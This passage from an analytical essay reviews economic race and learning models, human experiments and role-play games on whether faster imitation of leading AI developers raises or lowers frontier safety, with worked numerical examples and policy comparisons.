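Imitation may also bring more labs to the frontier. In Gan's model, if the other settings stay the same, labs put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research when there are two labs, 50 percent when there are three and 95 percent when there are four. This is because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from and counts a smaller share of the danger as its own. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the share spent on research can fall as labs join, but the total risk still rises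 in the cases Gan calculates. Gan reports that Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety towards speed. Their model divides a fixed amount of resources among the firms, whereas each new lab in Gan's model brings its own.

The percentages aren't forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses $\kappa$ so that racing labs put half of their computing power into research. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk instead, a common rule reduces the risk to 3.8 percent. The contest then accounts for 44 percent of the difference between racing and the common rule, down from 65 percent. Both figures are averages over the two orders in which the calculation can remove the contest and the labs' neglect of shared danger.

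### A follower that learns from the leader

The models so far don't have a follower that gains on the leader by copying it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, includes one. The leader and the follower are countries, and the follower's capability $F_B$ grows according to

$$\dot F_B=\text{own research}+\delta\,(F-F_B).$$

Each month, diffusion closes a fraction $\delta$ of the gap between the leader's capability $F$ and the follower's. Copying is therefore fast when the follower is far behind and slows toward zero as the follower catches up.

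If the follower's own research adds a constant $a$ per month and the gap is $G$ when the leader stops, the follower draws level after

$$\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

months. A follower that had been keeping pace with the leader has a calendar lag of $G/(a+\delta G)$. These formulas make it possible to infer how much a follower depends on copying from its lag and its catch-up time. Gan starts with a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time. In the version of the model where computing power grows and better AI speeds up research, these numbers imply that diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. Both starting numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project, so the 81 percent isn't a measurement. In the constant-speed version, changing the lag to eight months while keeping the 12-month catch-up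 time reduces the share from 80 to 58 percent.

The more a follower depends on copying, the more freedom the leader has to pause. If the lag stays at six months but diffusion supplies only 41 percent of the follower's progress, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 7.6. With no diffusion, it is six months.

For a given follower, faster diffusion shortens the pause a leader can take without losing its lead. Gan compares the main scenario with one in which diffusion is half as fast, and finds that the maximum pause increases from 12 months to 15.2. If the leader does safety research throughout the maximum pause in each case, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 29 percent to 18 percent with the slower diffusion. About four of those 11 percentage points come from the follower's slower progress, and about seven from the leader's longer pause.

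This calculation is the most direct estimate in these models of the effect of slower imitation, and it favours slower imitation. It assumes that the leader uses the extra time to pause and that the danger ends when either country reaches the final level of capability, perhaps because that country can then protect everyone. If the follower instead continues to the final level itself, the chance of catastrophe in the main scenario is 94 percent even when the leader takes its longest pause.

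The timing of the leader's caution matters too. When both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. A monthly limit on the leader's risk raises it to 97 percent, because the leader slows down only once systems are already very capable, and the follower catches up with a dangerous system of its own. If the leader is cautious throughout, using 5 percent of its computing power for capability research and 25 percent for safety, the chance is 41 percent.

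A pause by both countries avoids that problem, but Gan finds that it is harder to maintain when the countries are close. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes research later can advance faster. In the main scenario, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it resumed at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it resumed two years later. With the costs and benefits that Gan assumes, an agreement can last about 19 months. A follower that is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research could catch up in 4.4 months if it resumed at the start. An agreement with that follower would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which costs more than the countries are willing to pay.

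In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader may want its rival to draw level, while Gan's leader must prevent it. This difference comes mostly from what happens after the rival draws level. In Gan's agreement, the country that is overtaken loses something important even if its rival's lead is temporary. But in the same scenario, a follower that relies on copying can't keep its lead for long, because once it is ahead it has nothing to copy, and its own research is only 13 percent as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability and date. If it cheats from the start of a three-year pause, it overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader still reaches the final level first after restarting. So a follower of this kind is a serious threat only if a temporary lead is enough to do lasting damage, for example through a military advantage.

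Capability can spread without safety, and Gan calculates how much difference that makes. The table gives the chance that either country causes a catastrophe if both continue to the final level. In the first column of results, the follower learns about safety half as fast as a leader at full speed. In the last column, it also adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

| What the leader does | Follower learns half as fast | Follower learns equally fast | Follower also adopts half of leader's progress |
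|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Takes its longest pause, with safety research | 94% | 62% | 47% |
| Uses 7.7% of computing power for capability research and 25% for safety | 90% | 51% | 35% |

The fall from 90 to 35 percent comes entirely from the follower's system becoming less dangerous, since the leader's safety knowledge is the same in every column. Within the scenario, this strongly supports sharing safety methods with followers. It doesn't show whether followers' experience would improve the leader's next system. Sharing achieves much less when the leader races, probably because the leader has learned less that is worth sharing.

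### When customers leave an unsafe developer

In all of these models, caution puts a developer at a disadvantage in the race. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a commercial penalty for carelessness. In each round, two teams choose whether to pay for precautions, and they share the market in proportion to their speed. If a team skips precautions, there is some chance that people find out, in which case nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing from the market in that round.

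Suppose that skipping precautions doubles a team's speed, so it takes two thirds of the market from a careful rival, and that precautions cost 5 percent of the market's value. Leaving aside the prize for winning and the risk of disaster, a careful team facing a careful rival earns 45 percent of the market's value. A careless team facing the same rival earns 67 percent if nobody finds out. A team earns more on average by being careful if the chance of discovery is above about a third.

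Faster imitation could strengthen this incentive. Customers who learn that the leader's system is unsafe can easily leave if a follower offers something nearly as good, but they may stay if there is no alternative. In the model, a team exposed as unsafe loses everything regardless of how good its rival's product is, so the calculation probably overstates the penalty for a leader that is far ahead.

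Like other commercial incentives, the threat of losing customers to a close follower encourages only the precautions that customers or investigators can check before a disaster. For rare failures that nobody has seen yet, this threat does not offset the pressure the follower puts on the leader to move faster.

### Where safety knowledge comes from

None of these models lets followers discover something about a copied system that would make the leader's next system safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, safety always reduces speed by one unit, however many people have studied earlier systems. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* also gives precautions a fixed cost. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do. As Fudenberg and Koh describe it, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's (2022) model does let competitors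 learn more, but by waiting before they use a risky technology.

The two models by Gan come closer to including shared evidence. Safety knowledge depends on time and on how much computing power goes to safety research, and in *Agreements Have a Clock* imitation can pass that knowledge from the leader to the follower. But the leader still doesn't learn from followers. These models can show how imitation puts pressure on a leader or reduces the reward for racing. They can't show whether shared evidence makes up for the harm, because they leave out the evidence effect that defenders of faster imitation have in mind.

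It isn't hard to see where the effect would enter. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, let a unit of safety cost $p$ units of speed instead of one. The leader's safety becomes

$$s=\frac{\Delta}{pe},$$

up to a maximum of 1. If faster imitation halves the lead and what followers learn also halves the cost of safety, the leader is exactly as safe as before. If the cost falls by only a quarter, safety falls by a third.

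In Fudenberg and Koh's model, shared evidence would make the safety threshold rise faster. Raising $g$ from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the cutoffs in the earlier example from 0.5 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.5. A constant hazard of 0.9, at which the firms might either race or pace before the change, then rules out the racing pattern.

Developers may, however, use some of the improvement to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the labs don't change how they divide their computing power. But the labs respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, so the chance falls only to 66 percent and about a quarter of the safety gain is lost.

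## Learning models: when shared evidence outweighs lost investment

The race models leave out what a leader can learn from other developers' tests. Economists have studied this kind of learning in settings such as drug trials, oil exploration and aircraft batteries. Their results help show when a closer follower would teach the leader enough to make up for the safety investment it discourages.

### Waiting for someone else to take the risk

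Suppose several firms can each use a familiar technology or try a new one whose quality none of them knows. If they can see one another's results, each trial teaches all of them, but only the firm that runs it bears the cost. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, describe two effects. The free-rider effect is that each firm would like to wait and learn from the others' trials. But there is also an encouragement effect: a firm may run more trials now if the results could lead others to run theirs sooner, because it will learn from those too.

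Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, work out how much free-riding can cost. In their model, a good new technology produces successes at random times and a bad one never does. The firms lose confidence while nothing happens, and the first success settles the question. If $N$ firms acted together, they would give up once the probability that the technology is good fell to

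$$p^*_N=\frac{\mu s}{(\mu+N)(g-s)+\mu s},$$

where $s$ is the income from the familiar technology, $g$ is the average income from a good new one, and $\mu$ is the firms' discount rate divided by the rate of successes.

Suppose $g$ is twice $s$ and $\mu$ is 1. One firm alone gives up when the probability falls to 33 percent, while five firms cooperating continue until it falls to 14 percent. Starting from even odds, the five would do about 2.6 times as much testing in total as the single firm before giving up. But if they act separately and watch each other, they generally stop at 33 percent, just as a single firm would. Keller and colleagues find that the firms can get close to the cooperative amount of testing only by taking turns at smaller and smaller trials.

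This model has no encouragement effect, because a firm can persuade others to continue only by succeeding, and once it has succeeded it has nothing left to learn from them.

Evidence of safety is usually different, because it consists mostly of failures that don't happen. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) studies a technology that may fail often or rarely. Its example is the lithium-ion battery, which Airbus dropped from its A350 after a series of incidents on Boeing's 787. Each month without a failure makes every firm a little more confident but doesn't settle the question, so a firm's own good record can encourage other firms to run trials that the firm can still learn from. In Keller and Rady's model, firms with others to learn from will always try a technology at somewhat worse odds than a lone firm would accept. But free-riding has a stronger effect, so they try it less than they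 would if they cooperated.

When the firms are confident enough that the new technology is worth using for its own sake, free-riding disappears. In the version of the model where a good technology never fails, they all use it until a failure occurs, as they would if they cooperated.

Ordinary use of AI is probably close to this last case. Developers release systems to earn money, and evidence about failures is a by-product. Free-riding is more likely with expensive tests that earn nothing, such as a months-long search for a rare failure. A leader that expects a close follower to run such a test may skip it, so some of the follower's evidence would replace the leader's own.

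In these models, a failure harms only the firm that has it, and the firm survives. More trials are then good, because firms left to themselves run too few. If a failure also harms outsiders, the encouragement effect can lead firms to impose risks on them. If the failure is catastrophic, firms learn from it too late to prevent the harm.

### Learning from a technology in use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people don't learn about a technology's harms any faster when more of them use it. In their model, a new technology may or may not be prone to disaster, and society becomes more confident that it isn't as time passes without one. Suppose people start with a 20 percent belief that the technology is disaster-prone, and that disasters occur at a rate of 0.5 a year if it is. Two years without a disaster reduce the belief to about 8 percent,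 whether ten people use the technology or ten million. They defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that a new technology should spread slowly at first and faster as confidence in its safety grows, because some industries that have adopted it can't give it up after a disaster. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt it too soon. If copying puts a capability into more hands earlier, then in this model a disaster would do more damage, and any warning would come no sooner.

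*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes the opposite, that harms come to light through use. (Joshua Gans is not the Gan of the race models.) In its two-period model, a regulator chooses what share of possible uses to allow in the first period. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm in time equals that share.

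Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period, a harmful technology also does damage of 3, and the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. If the chance of harm is 45 percent, full use in the first period has an expected value of $1-0.45\times3=-0.35$, but it reveals whether the technology is harmful. There is a 55 percent chance that it is safe and the regulator can allow full use in the second period too, which adds an expected value of $0.9\times0.55\times1=0.495$. This gain exceeds the expected first-period loss, so allowing full use is better than learning nothing. This changes if the regulator can't undo first-period use. The table gives the best share of uses to allow at the start, according to Gans's payoff formulas.

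| Chance that the technology is harmful | Use can be reversed | Use can't be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 59% |
| 45% | 100% | 0% |

A follower that runs its model on its own computers can withdraw it if something goes wrong, but nobody can recall weights that other people have already downloaded. So if harms come to light only through use, a copied model that its developer can still withdraw is a better way to find them than one whose weights are published, as long as outsiders can study it closely enough.

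Each assumption is probably right for some failures. Testers can find out in a laboratory whether a model will help with a dangerous request, but they may need to observe millions of conversations to see how a model affects people who rely on it for months. Faster imitation adds most to the second kind of evidence, which concerns harm that may also be the hardest to undo.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if a technology could do large damage, faster improvement means it should eventually spread more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage if it turns out to be harmful, and a short delay loses little compared with very large future gains. Faster imitation could therefore do harm in two ways, if it speeds up the frontier and also spreads each new capability sooner.

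Copying also affects which designs people learn about. Gans argues in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024) that people discover harms mainly in the technologies they adopt. He describes how light-water nuclear reactors became the standard after their use in submarines drew in private investment, although heavy-water reactors were probably safer. Followers that copy the leader's design add evidence about it, which helps a leader that plans to keep it, but they learn little about other designs that might be safer. Gans doesn't conclude that regulators should always spread research across designs, because more work on the leading one may make it valuable enough to use despite its harms.

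### How much a follower's tests are worth

Suppose a leader wants to show that its next system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. If the failure rate is $p$, the chance of completing $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, this chance drops to 5 percent after about 30,000 runs. So 30,000 runs without a failure show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. A leader that can do 10,000 runs a month needs three months to complete them.

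Now suppose a follower does 20,000 runs a month on its own system, also without a failure, and shares the results. Its system isn't the one that the leader wants to release, so each run should count for less. If each counts as a fraction $w$ of one of the leader's runs, the leader needs

$$\frac{30{,}000}{10{,}000+20{,}000w}\ \text{months}.$$

That is two months at a weight of a quarter and 2.7 months at a weight of a twentieth. In the second case, the follower's much larger number of tests saves only about eight days.

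A shorter lag should raise the weight, because a follower four months behind is likely to have a system more like the leader's next one than a follower eight months behind does. Gans (2026) formalizes a similar idea in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. Jagged intelligence means that an AI system can do one task well and fail at another that looks almost the same. Gans assumes that the right answers to nearby tasks are closely related and that uncertainty grows with the distance between tasks. His paper is about people learning where a single model is reliable, so applying it to two systems requires the further assumption that the distance between systems works like the distance between tasks.

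Giving every follower run the same weight also overstates the value of large numbers of tests. All of the follower's runs are on the same system, so adding runs can't remove the uncertainty about how that system differs from the leader's. Suppose this difference leaves as much uncertainty as there would be after 4,000 runs on the leader's own system. In a simple statistical model, 20,000 of the follower's runs are then worth about 3,300 of the leader's, and 200,000 are worth about 3,900. The leader would learn more from several followers whose systems differ from its own in different ways than from several copies of one model.

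What the follower tests also matters. Gans compares an AI model's knowledge to a bridge whose pylons are the tasks it can do correctly. If one gap between pylons is 2 metres long and the next is 8, someone crossing the bridge spends 80 percent of the walk on the long one. In his model, the average uncertainty within a gap is proportional to the gap's length. If the pylons instead stand for tasks that someone has tested, one new test in the middle of the long gap cuts the average uncertainty over the whole bridge by 47 percent, while one in the middle of the short gap cuts it by 3 percent. So a follower whose customers use its system for something new could teach the leader more than one that repeats the leader's tests many times.

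Counting runs works much less well for the rarest failures. To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10 million, the leader would need 30 million runs without a failure, which would take 250 years at 10,000 runs a month. Counting each of the follower's runs as a quarter of a run would reduce that to about 167 years. Ordinary use provides many more runs, but they are useful as evidence only if someone notices the failures. Otherwise, developers have to work out what could cause such a failure and look for that cause directly.

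A single failure in a follower's system can help with this more than thousands of successful runs. It can show the leader a fault to check for in its own system, which the leader can do within days. If the leader then changes its system, some of the earlier successful runs provide little evidence about the new version because they were on the old one.

### What safety investment buys

The loss on the other side depends on how much safety knowledge a leader gives up when it invests less. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses a simple formula for this. If a developer devotes a share $s$ of its computing power to safety research, it learns at a speed of

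$$y(s)=\frac12+\frac12\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}$$

compared with a developer that devotes 5 percent. The first half is learning that needs no computing power of its own, such as what a developer learns by studying the models its customers already use. The second half has diminishing returns, so four times the computing power doubles it.

If the safety share falls from 5 to 2.5 percent, $y$ falls from 1 to 0.854, so learning slows by about 15 percent. In Gan's main scenario, a year of research at the lower share would cut all later danger by 59 percent instead of 64 percent.

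This makes safety look fairly resilient to a loss of funding, but Gan assumed the formula rather than estimating it from data. He also keeps the safety share at or above 5 percent, so the calculation uses the formula outside the range he chose it for. The table shows how much the result depends on its two main assumptions.

| Learning that needs no computing power of its own | Slowdown with square-root returns | Slowdown with proportional returns |
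|---|---|---|
| Half | 15% | 25% |
| None | 29% | 50% |

The formula also leaves out the possibility that imitation reduces safety knowledge by leaving the leader with less computing power. In the formula, learning depends on the share of computing power that goes to safety, regardless of the total, so a leader that loses customers and buys fewer chips would learn just as quickly as before if it kept the same share. That is too optimistic if some safety experiments need a lot of computing power.

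Modest changes in the speed of learning can matter a great deal. Gan considers a rule that moves computing power from customers to safety research, so that customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise get during the dangerous period. Spread evenly, that loss allows a safety share of 14.8 percent, which by the formula makes learning 36 percent faster. If the developer does more of the safety work early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. Early work is more valuable because it reduces the danger at every later stage. The same should be true of evidence from followers, which is another reason a shorter lag could help.

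### Putting the effects together

Nobody has measured how much safety progress comes from a leader's investment and how much from shared evidence. The following numbers are invented, but they show what the answer depends on. Let $I$ be the leader's safety investment and $E$ the evidence it can use, each equal to 1 before imitation speeds up. Suppose investment carries 60 percent of safety progress and evidence 40 percent:

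$$\text{safety progress}=0.6I+0.4E.$$

If faster imitation cuts investment by 20 percent and raises usable evidence by 50 percent, progress is $0.6\times0.8+0.4\times1.5=1.08$, a gain of 8 percent. If usable evidence rises by only 10 percent, progress falls by 8 percent. The two effects cancel when evidence rises by 30 percent.

This formula favors imitation because it lets evidence replace investment completely. Incident reports are of little use if nobody at the leading developer has time to study them. A model can account for this by multiplying the inputs instead, so that progress is $I^{0.6}E^{0.4}$ and each input is worth less when the other is scarce. Evidence must then rise by about 40 percent to make up for the lost investment.

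Dividing safety progress by the speed of capability progress accounts for the pace effect and gives the safety progress per step of capability. If capability advances 15 percent faster, the 8 percent gain becomes a 6 percent loss.

| Rise in usable evidence | Inputs added | Inputs multiplied | Inputs added, capability 15% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8% | −9.1% | −20% |
| 30% | 0% | −2.9% | −13% |
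| 50% | +8% | +2.9% | −6% |

More generally, let $a$ be the weight on investment, $c$ the proportion by which investment falls and $g$ the proportion by which capability speeds up. When the inputs add, faster imitation makes the frontier safer if usable evidence rises by more than

$$\frac{ac+g}{1-a}.$$

In the example, evidence needs to rise by 30 percent if capability advances at the same speed, and by 67.5 percent if it advances 15 percent faster. If the leader instead slows by 5 percent because copying reduces the reward for new capabilities, evidence needs to rise by 17.5 percent. The extreme case that Gan studies would also make $g$ negative, because labs slow down when they publish every capability finding immediately.

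The break-even point also depends on the weight given to evidence. If evidence accounted for 20 percent of safety progress instead of 40, it would have to rise by 80 percent to offset the same 20 percent cut in investment. If it accounted for 60 percent, a rise of about 13 percent would be enough. Diminishing returns to investment strengthen the case for imitation. If the investment term followed a square root, as in the second half of Gan's formula, the 20 percent cut would do only about half as much harm, and the original break-even point would fall from 30 to 16 percent.

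The testing example shows how easily safety progress could either rise or fall. Suppose a shorter lag raises the weight on each of the follower's runs from a twentieth to a quarter. The leader's usable evidence rises 36 percent, from the equivalent of 11,000 runs a month to 15,000. With a 20 percent cut in investment and no change in the speed of capability, safety progress rises by 2.5 percent if the inputs add and falls by 1 percent if they multiply. If the leader also responds by cutting its own tests from 10,000 a month to 8,000, usable evidence rises by only 18 percent, and safety progress falls by about 5 percent even if the inputs add.

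The case for faster imitation therefore needs evidence that followers make enough discoveries the leader can use and wouldn't have made anyway, without speeding up capability too much. The case against it needs evidence that leaders cut safety investment when followers get closer.

### What four policies would change

A policy can affect one or more parts of this calculation. The table shows the most likely direct effects on the leader, based on the mechanisms described so far.

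| Policy | Safety investment | Usable evidence | Speed of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on distillation | Protects the leader's income | Less, or later | Uncertain |
| Compulsory incident sharing | Little direct change | More | Little change if reports omit technical secrets |
| Open release after a delay, compared with immediate release | Protects income during the delay | Later, and about an older system | Uncertain |
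| Joint slowdown | More time for safety work | More time to gather it | Slower |

Limits on distillation work mainly by lengthening the lag. Suppose they halve the increase in imitation and each resulting change in the example. Investment then falls by 10 percent instead of 20. If faster imitation would have raised usable evidence by 50 percent, it now raises it by 25 percent, and the gain in safety progress drops from 8 percent to 4. But if evidence would have risen by only 10 percent, the limits reduce a loss in safety progress from 8 percent to 4. Whether the limits make the frontier safer therefore depends on whether the extra imitation was helping. Their effect on safety is also worse if the leader enforces them by hiding information that outside researchers need.

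Requiring developers to report serious failures to one another, perhaps through a regulator, is more promising because it can increase evidence without shortening the lag. In the example where imitation raises usable evidence by only 10 percent, reports that added another 20 percentage points would let the leader break even again.

Such a rule has to deal with free-riding, however. A developer that can read its rivals' reports has less reason to search for the same failures itself, and one that must report whatever it finds may prefer not to look. Requiring certain tests would help with both problems. The jagged-intelligence model also suggests that reports should describe the task and the system in enough detail for other developers to tell whether the failure is relevant to their own systems, though that detail may also help rivals copy the system.

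A developer that publishes its weights after a delay can earn money from a model first and let outsiders study it later. A longer delay protects more income but makes the findings less relevant to the next system. In the testing example, the findings could lose most of their value if the delay cuts the weight given to them from a quarter to a twentieth. Even a late release adds more evidence than never releasing the weights. But a release can't be undone, so by Gans's argument the developer should be more confident that the model is safe before publishing its weights than before offering a service it can withdraw.

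A joint slowdown works mostly by slowing capability growth. If it removed the 15 percent increase in the example, a loss of 6 percent would become a gain of 8 percent. The slowdown may also make evidence more relevant, because followers have longer to study systems like the leader's current one before the next arrives. Fudenberg and Koh show that faster safety progress makes firms more willing to slow down together. Sharing evidence and slowing down could therefore support each other, as long as firms don't use the evidence to build more capable systems.

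### When developers spend safety on speed

That condition may not hold. The calculation so far assumes that safety knowledge always makes systems safer, but a developer can also use it to build a more capable system at the same level of risk. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore this possibility. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the tool with Trager, imagines a breakthrough that makes many AI systems cheap to align with human values. In this scenario, every company learns about the breakthrough, yet several years later their systems are as risky as before.

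The explanation is risk compensation, which means taking more risk when an activity becomes safer. A driver with a seatbelt may drive a little faster, but usually not enough to cancel the belt's protection. Developers also have to compete, so they may give up more of the safety benefit, and in the model they can give up all of it.

A simpler example with a single developer shows how this can happen. Suppose a system of performance $q$ avoids disaster with probability $1-cq$, where $c$ is the danger that comes with each unit of performance. The system is worth $q$ if there is no disaster and nothing if there is. The developer chooses $q$ to maximise $q(1-cq)$, which gives

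$$q=\frac{1}{2c}.$$

The chance of avoiding disaster is then 50 percent for any value of $c$. If shared evidence halves the danger per unit of performance, the developer doubles performance, and the chance of disaster stays at 50 percent.

Now suppose performance can't go above 1, perhaps because the developer has no more chips. The table compares this developer with a careless one that always builds the most capable system it can.

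| Danger per unit of performance, $c$ | Performance chosen | Chance of avoiding disaster | Same chance for a careless developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 90% | 90% |

Better safety knowledge doesn't make the first developer's systems safer until that developer reaches the limit on performance. After that, all of the improvement goes into safety. The careless developer's systems become safer from the start because it is already at the limit and cannot take more risk. Modeling Cooperation likewise concludes from the full model that small safety improvements may help most when developers care little about safety, while developers that are already somewhat careful may need a large improvement before their systems become safer.

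In some versions of the full model, a safety improvement raises the total risk. Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely, because the improvement would have to work equally well at every level of performance, and the result also depends on a particular rule for who wins the competition. Developers are more likely to lose only part of the benefit, as in Gan's race model, where they lose about a quarter. In the combined calculation, an 8 percent gain in safety progress disappears if developers respond by advancing capability 8 percent faster.

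Modeling Cooperation notes that a safety improvement could also lead researchers to develop technologies that raise the limit on performance, and that developers would then offset some of the safety benefit by increasing performance. Many safety methods could have this effect. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, so a developer might adopt it for commercial reasons and build more ambitious products with it.

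The effect of lost income may also depend on how developers trade safety against performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that cheaper computing power can make developers' systems more or less safe, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with additional computing power. A leader that loses income to copying and buys fewer chips may therefore become less safe if safety improves faster, but could become somewhat safer if performance does. Gan's model leaves out this difference because it assumes that safety learning depends only on the share of computing power.

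Risk compensation is a strong reason not to count every shared safety method as a gain, but it applies less to evidence of danger. Suppose the developer in the table believes $c$ is 0.5 when it is really 0.8. It builds a system with a performance of 1, and its chance of avoiding disaster is 20 percent instead of the 50 percent it expects. If a follower's failure reveals the true value, the developer reduces performance to 0.63 and its chance of avoiding disaster rises to 50 percent. Followers therefore help such a leader most when they find dangers it has underestimated. If they find that a danger is smaller than the leader feared, the leader may move faster.

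## Experiments on racing behaviour and on model copying

Some race models predict that a leader will take fewer precautions when a rival gets close. The case for shared evidence depends on the leader being able to learn something about its own system from a follower's. Researchers have tested parts of both ideas by putting people in simulated races and by training one AI model on another's outputs.

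### A race between paid volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online, paired them at random and asked each to act for a company racing another for technological supremacy. Of the 471 recruits, 340 finished the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338.

In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development, and each then saw what the other had done. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more points in the round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

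The winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In a nine-round game, a player who always chose unsafe development against a rival who never did would earn an average of 109 points in the 10 percent group, 49 in the 60 percent group and 12 in the 90 percent group. Two players who always chose safe development would earn 59 each. But one unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to beat a rival who made none, and it carried only a 10 percent chance of a setback even in the 90 percent group.

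Participants made the unsafe choice 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but the data didn't support it. Participants' choices in a separate gambling task didn't predict how much risk they took in the race.

The 10 percent group took significantly more risk than the others in a simple comparison. But the researchers added that group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The difference was no longer significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

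The rival's behaviour predicted players' choices much better. After a rival's unsafe move, a player's odds of making an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high, so a player who would otherwise choose unsafely half the time would do so about 70 percent of the time. Players who were behind also made unsafe choices more often than players who were ahead.

Both patterns come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned. In the statistical model they had registered beforehand, neither the rival's last move (p = 0.057) nor the player's position (p = 0.064) was significant at the usual 5 percent level. That model allows some pairs to be less careful than others in general, so it attributes less of a player's behaviour to the rival's last move. Both patterns are plausible, but they need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

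To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies. When the maximum risk is 10 percent, always choosing unsafely does well. When it is 90 percent, the only equilibrium strategy of the four is to start safe and then copy the rival's last move. Two players who follow it stay safe throughout, much as two firms can keep each other moving slowly in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

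### What the experiment says about leaders

The paper mostly discusses players who fall behind, whereas the investment effect is about a leader whose rival is gaining. The published estimates allow a rough calculation for such a leader. The table shows how the odds of an unsafe choice change when a player's lead shrinks by one step, depending on what both players did in the previous round.

| Player's last choice | Rival's last choice | Change in the odds of an unsafe choice |
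|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | +34% |
| Safe | Unsafe | +8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | −16% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −19% |

For a player who would otherwise make an unsafe choice half the time, the increase in the top row raises that chance to 57 percent. Armstrong and colleagues' race model predicts a change in this direction. The estimate is only just significant, with a p-value of 0.048, and it isn't significant when the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices.

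In the bottom two rows, a leader who is already taking risks appears to become more careful as the rival approaches. But players get ahead by making unsafe choices, so those with long leads are often people who like taking risks. That could make a long lead look like a cause of risk-taking when it is partly a result. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading their estimates as the effect of one move on the next.

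The analysis also fits a single straight line to leading and trailing players together. The increase in the top row could therefore come entirely from players who take more risks as they fall further behind, while leaders hardly react.

The rules of the game encourage the same pattern. Only a winner can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose has little to fear from an unsafe choice, while a player who is ahead has the most to fear. In reality, a follower that caused an AI disaster would suffer from it too, and so might everyone else. The experiment is therefore better evidence about followers than about leaders, and even the followers' behaviour may be largely due to this rule.

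If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, it gives some support to the view that faster imitation makes the frontier safer. A follower that can catch up by copying has less need to cut corners on safety. If leaders respond to their rivals' behaviour, as the participants did, a more careful follower could make the leader more careful too.

Earlier research on contests supports the same conclusion. Fernández Domingos and Han summarise experiments in which people often took greater risks when a contest was closer to winner-take-all. Imitation that gives the loser a share of the market makes a race less winner-take-all, which is how it lowers the danger in Gan's model of competing labs. In the same research, people also often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win, so a follower with no way to catch up may be especially dangerous.

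None of this measures how faster imitation affects a leader, because players in the race experiment can't copy each other. A similar game could test this directly. After each round, the computer could move the trailing player forward by a fixed share of the gap, say 10 percent for some pairs and 50 percent for others. Players would divide a budget between progress and precautions, and a disaster would harm both of them. The difference in leaders' spending on precautions between the two groups would measure the investment effect. To include the evidence effect, the experimenters could let the follower discover hazards that also lie on the leader's path.

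### Role-playing the leaders of companies and states

Experiments in which players choose between two buttons leave out treaty negotiations and concerns about elections. Researchers have tried to make the setting more realistic with Intelligence Rising, a strategy game in which participants act as the leaders of the companies and states involved in AI development. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on several years of running the game.

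They acknowledge the limits of role-play. Most of their players came from the United States and Europe and were much more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. It isn't clear that the players who seemed confident were more accurate. Even Americans found it hard to switch quickly between playing presidents of different parties. The players' lack of ease with Chinese roles is a serious weakness for questions about imitation, since many of the followers that American developers worry about are Chinese. A game in which the Chinese company races recklessly may mostly reflect what Western players expect of Chinese companies.

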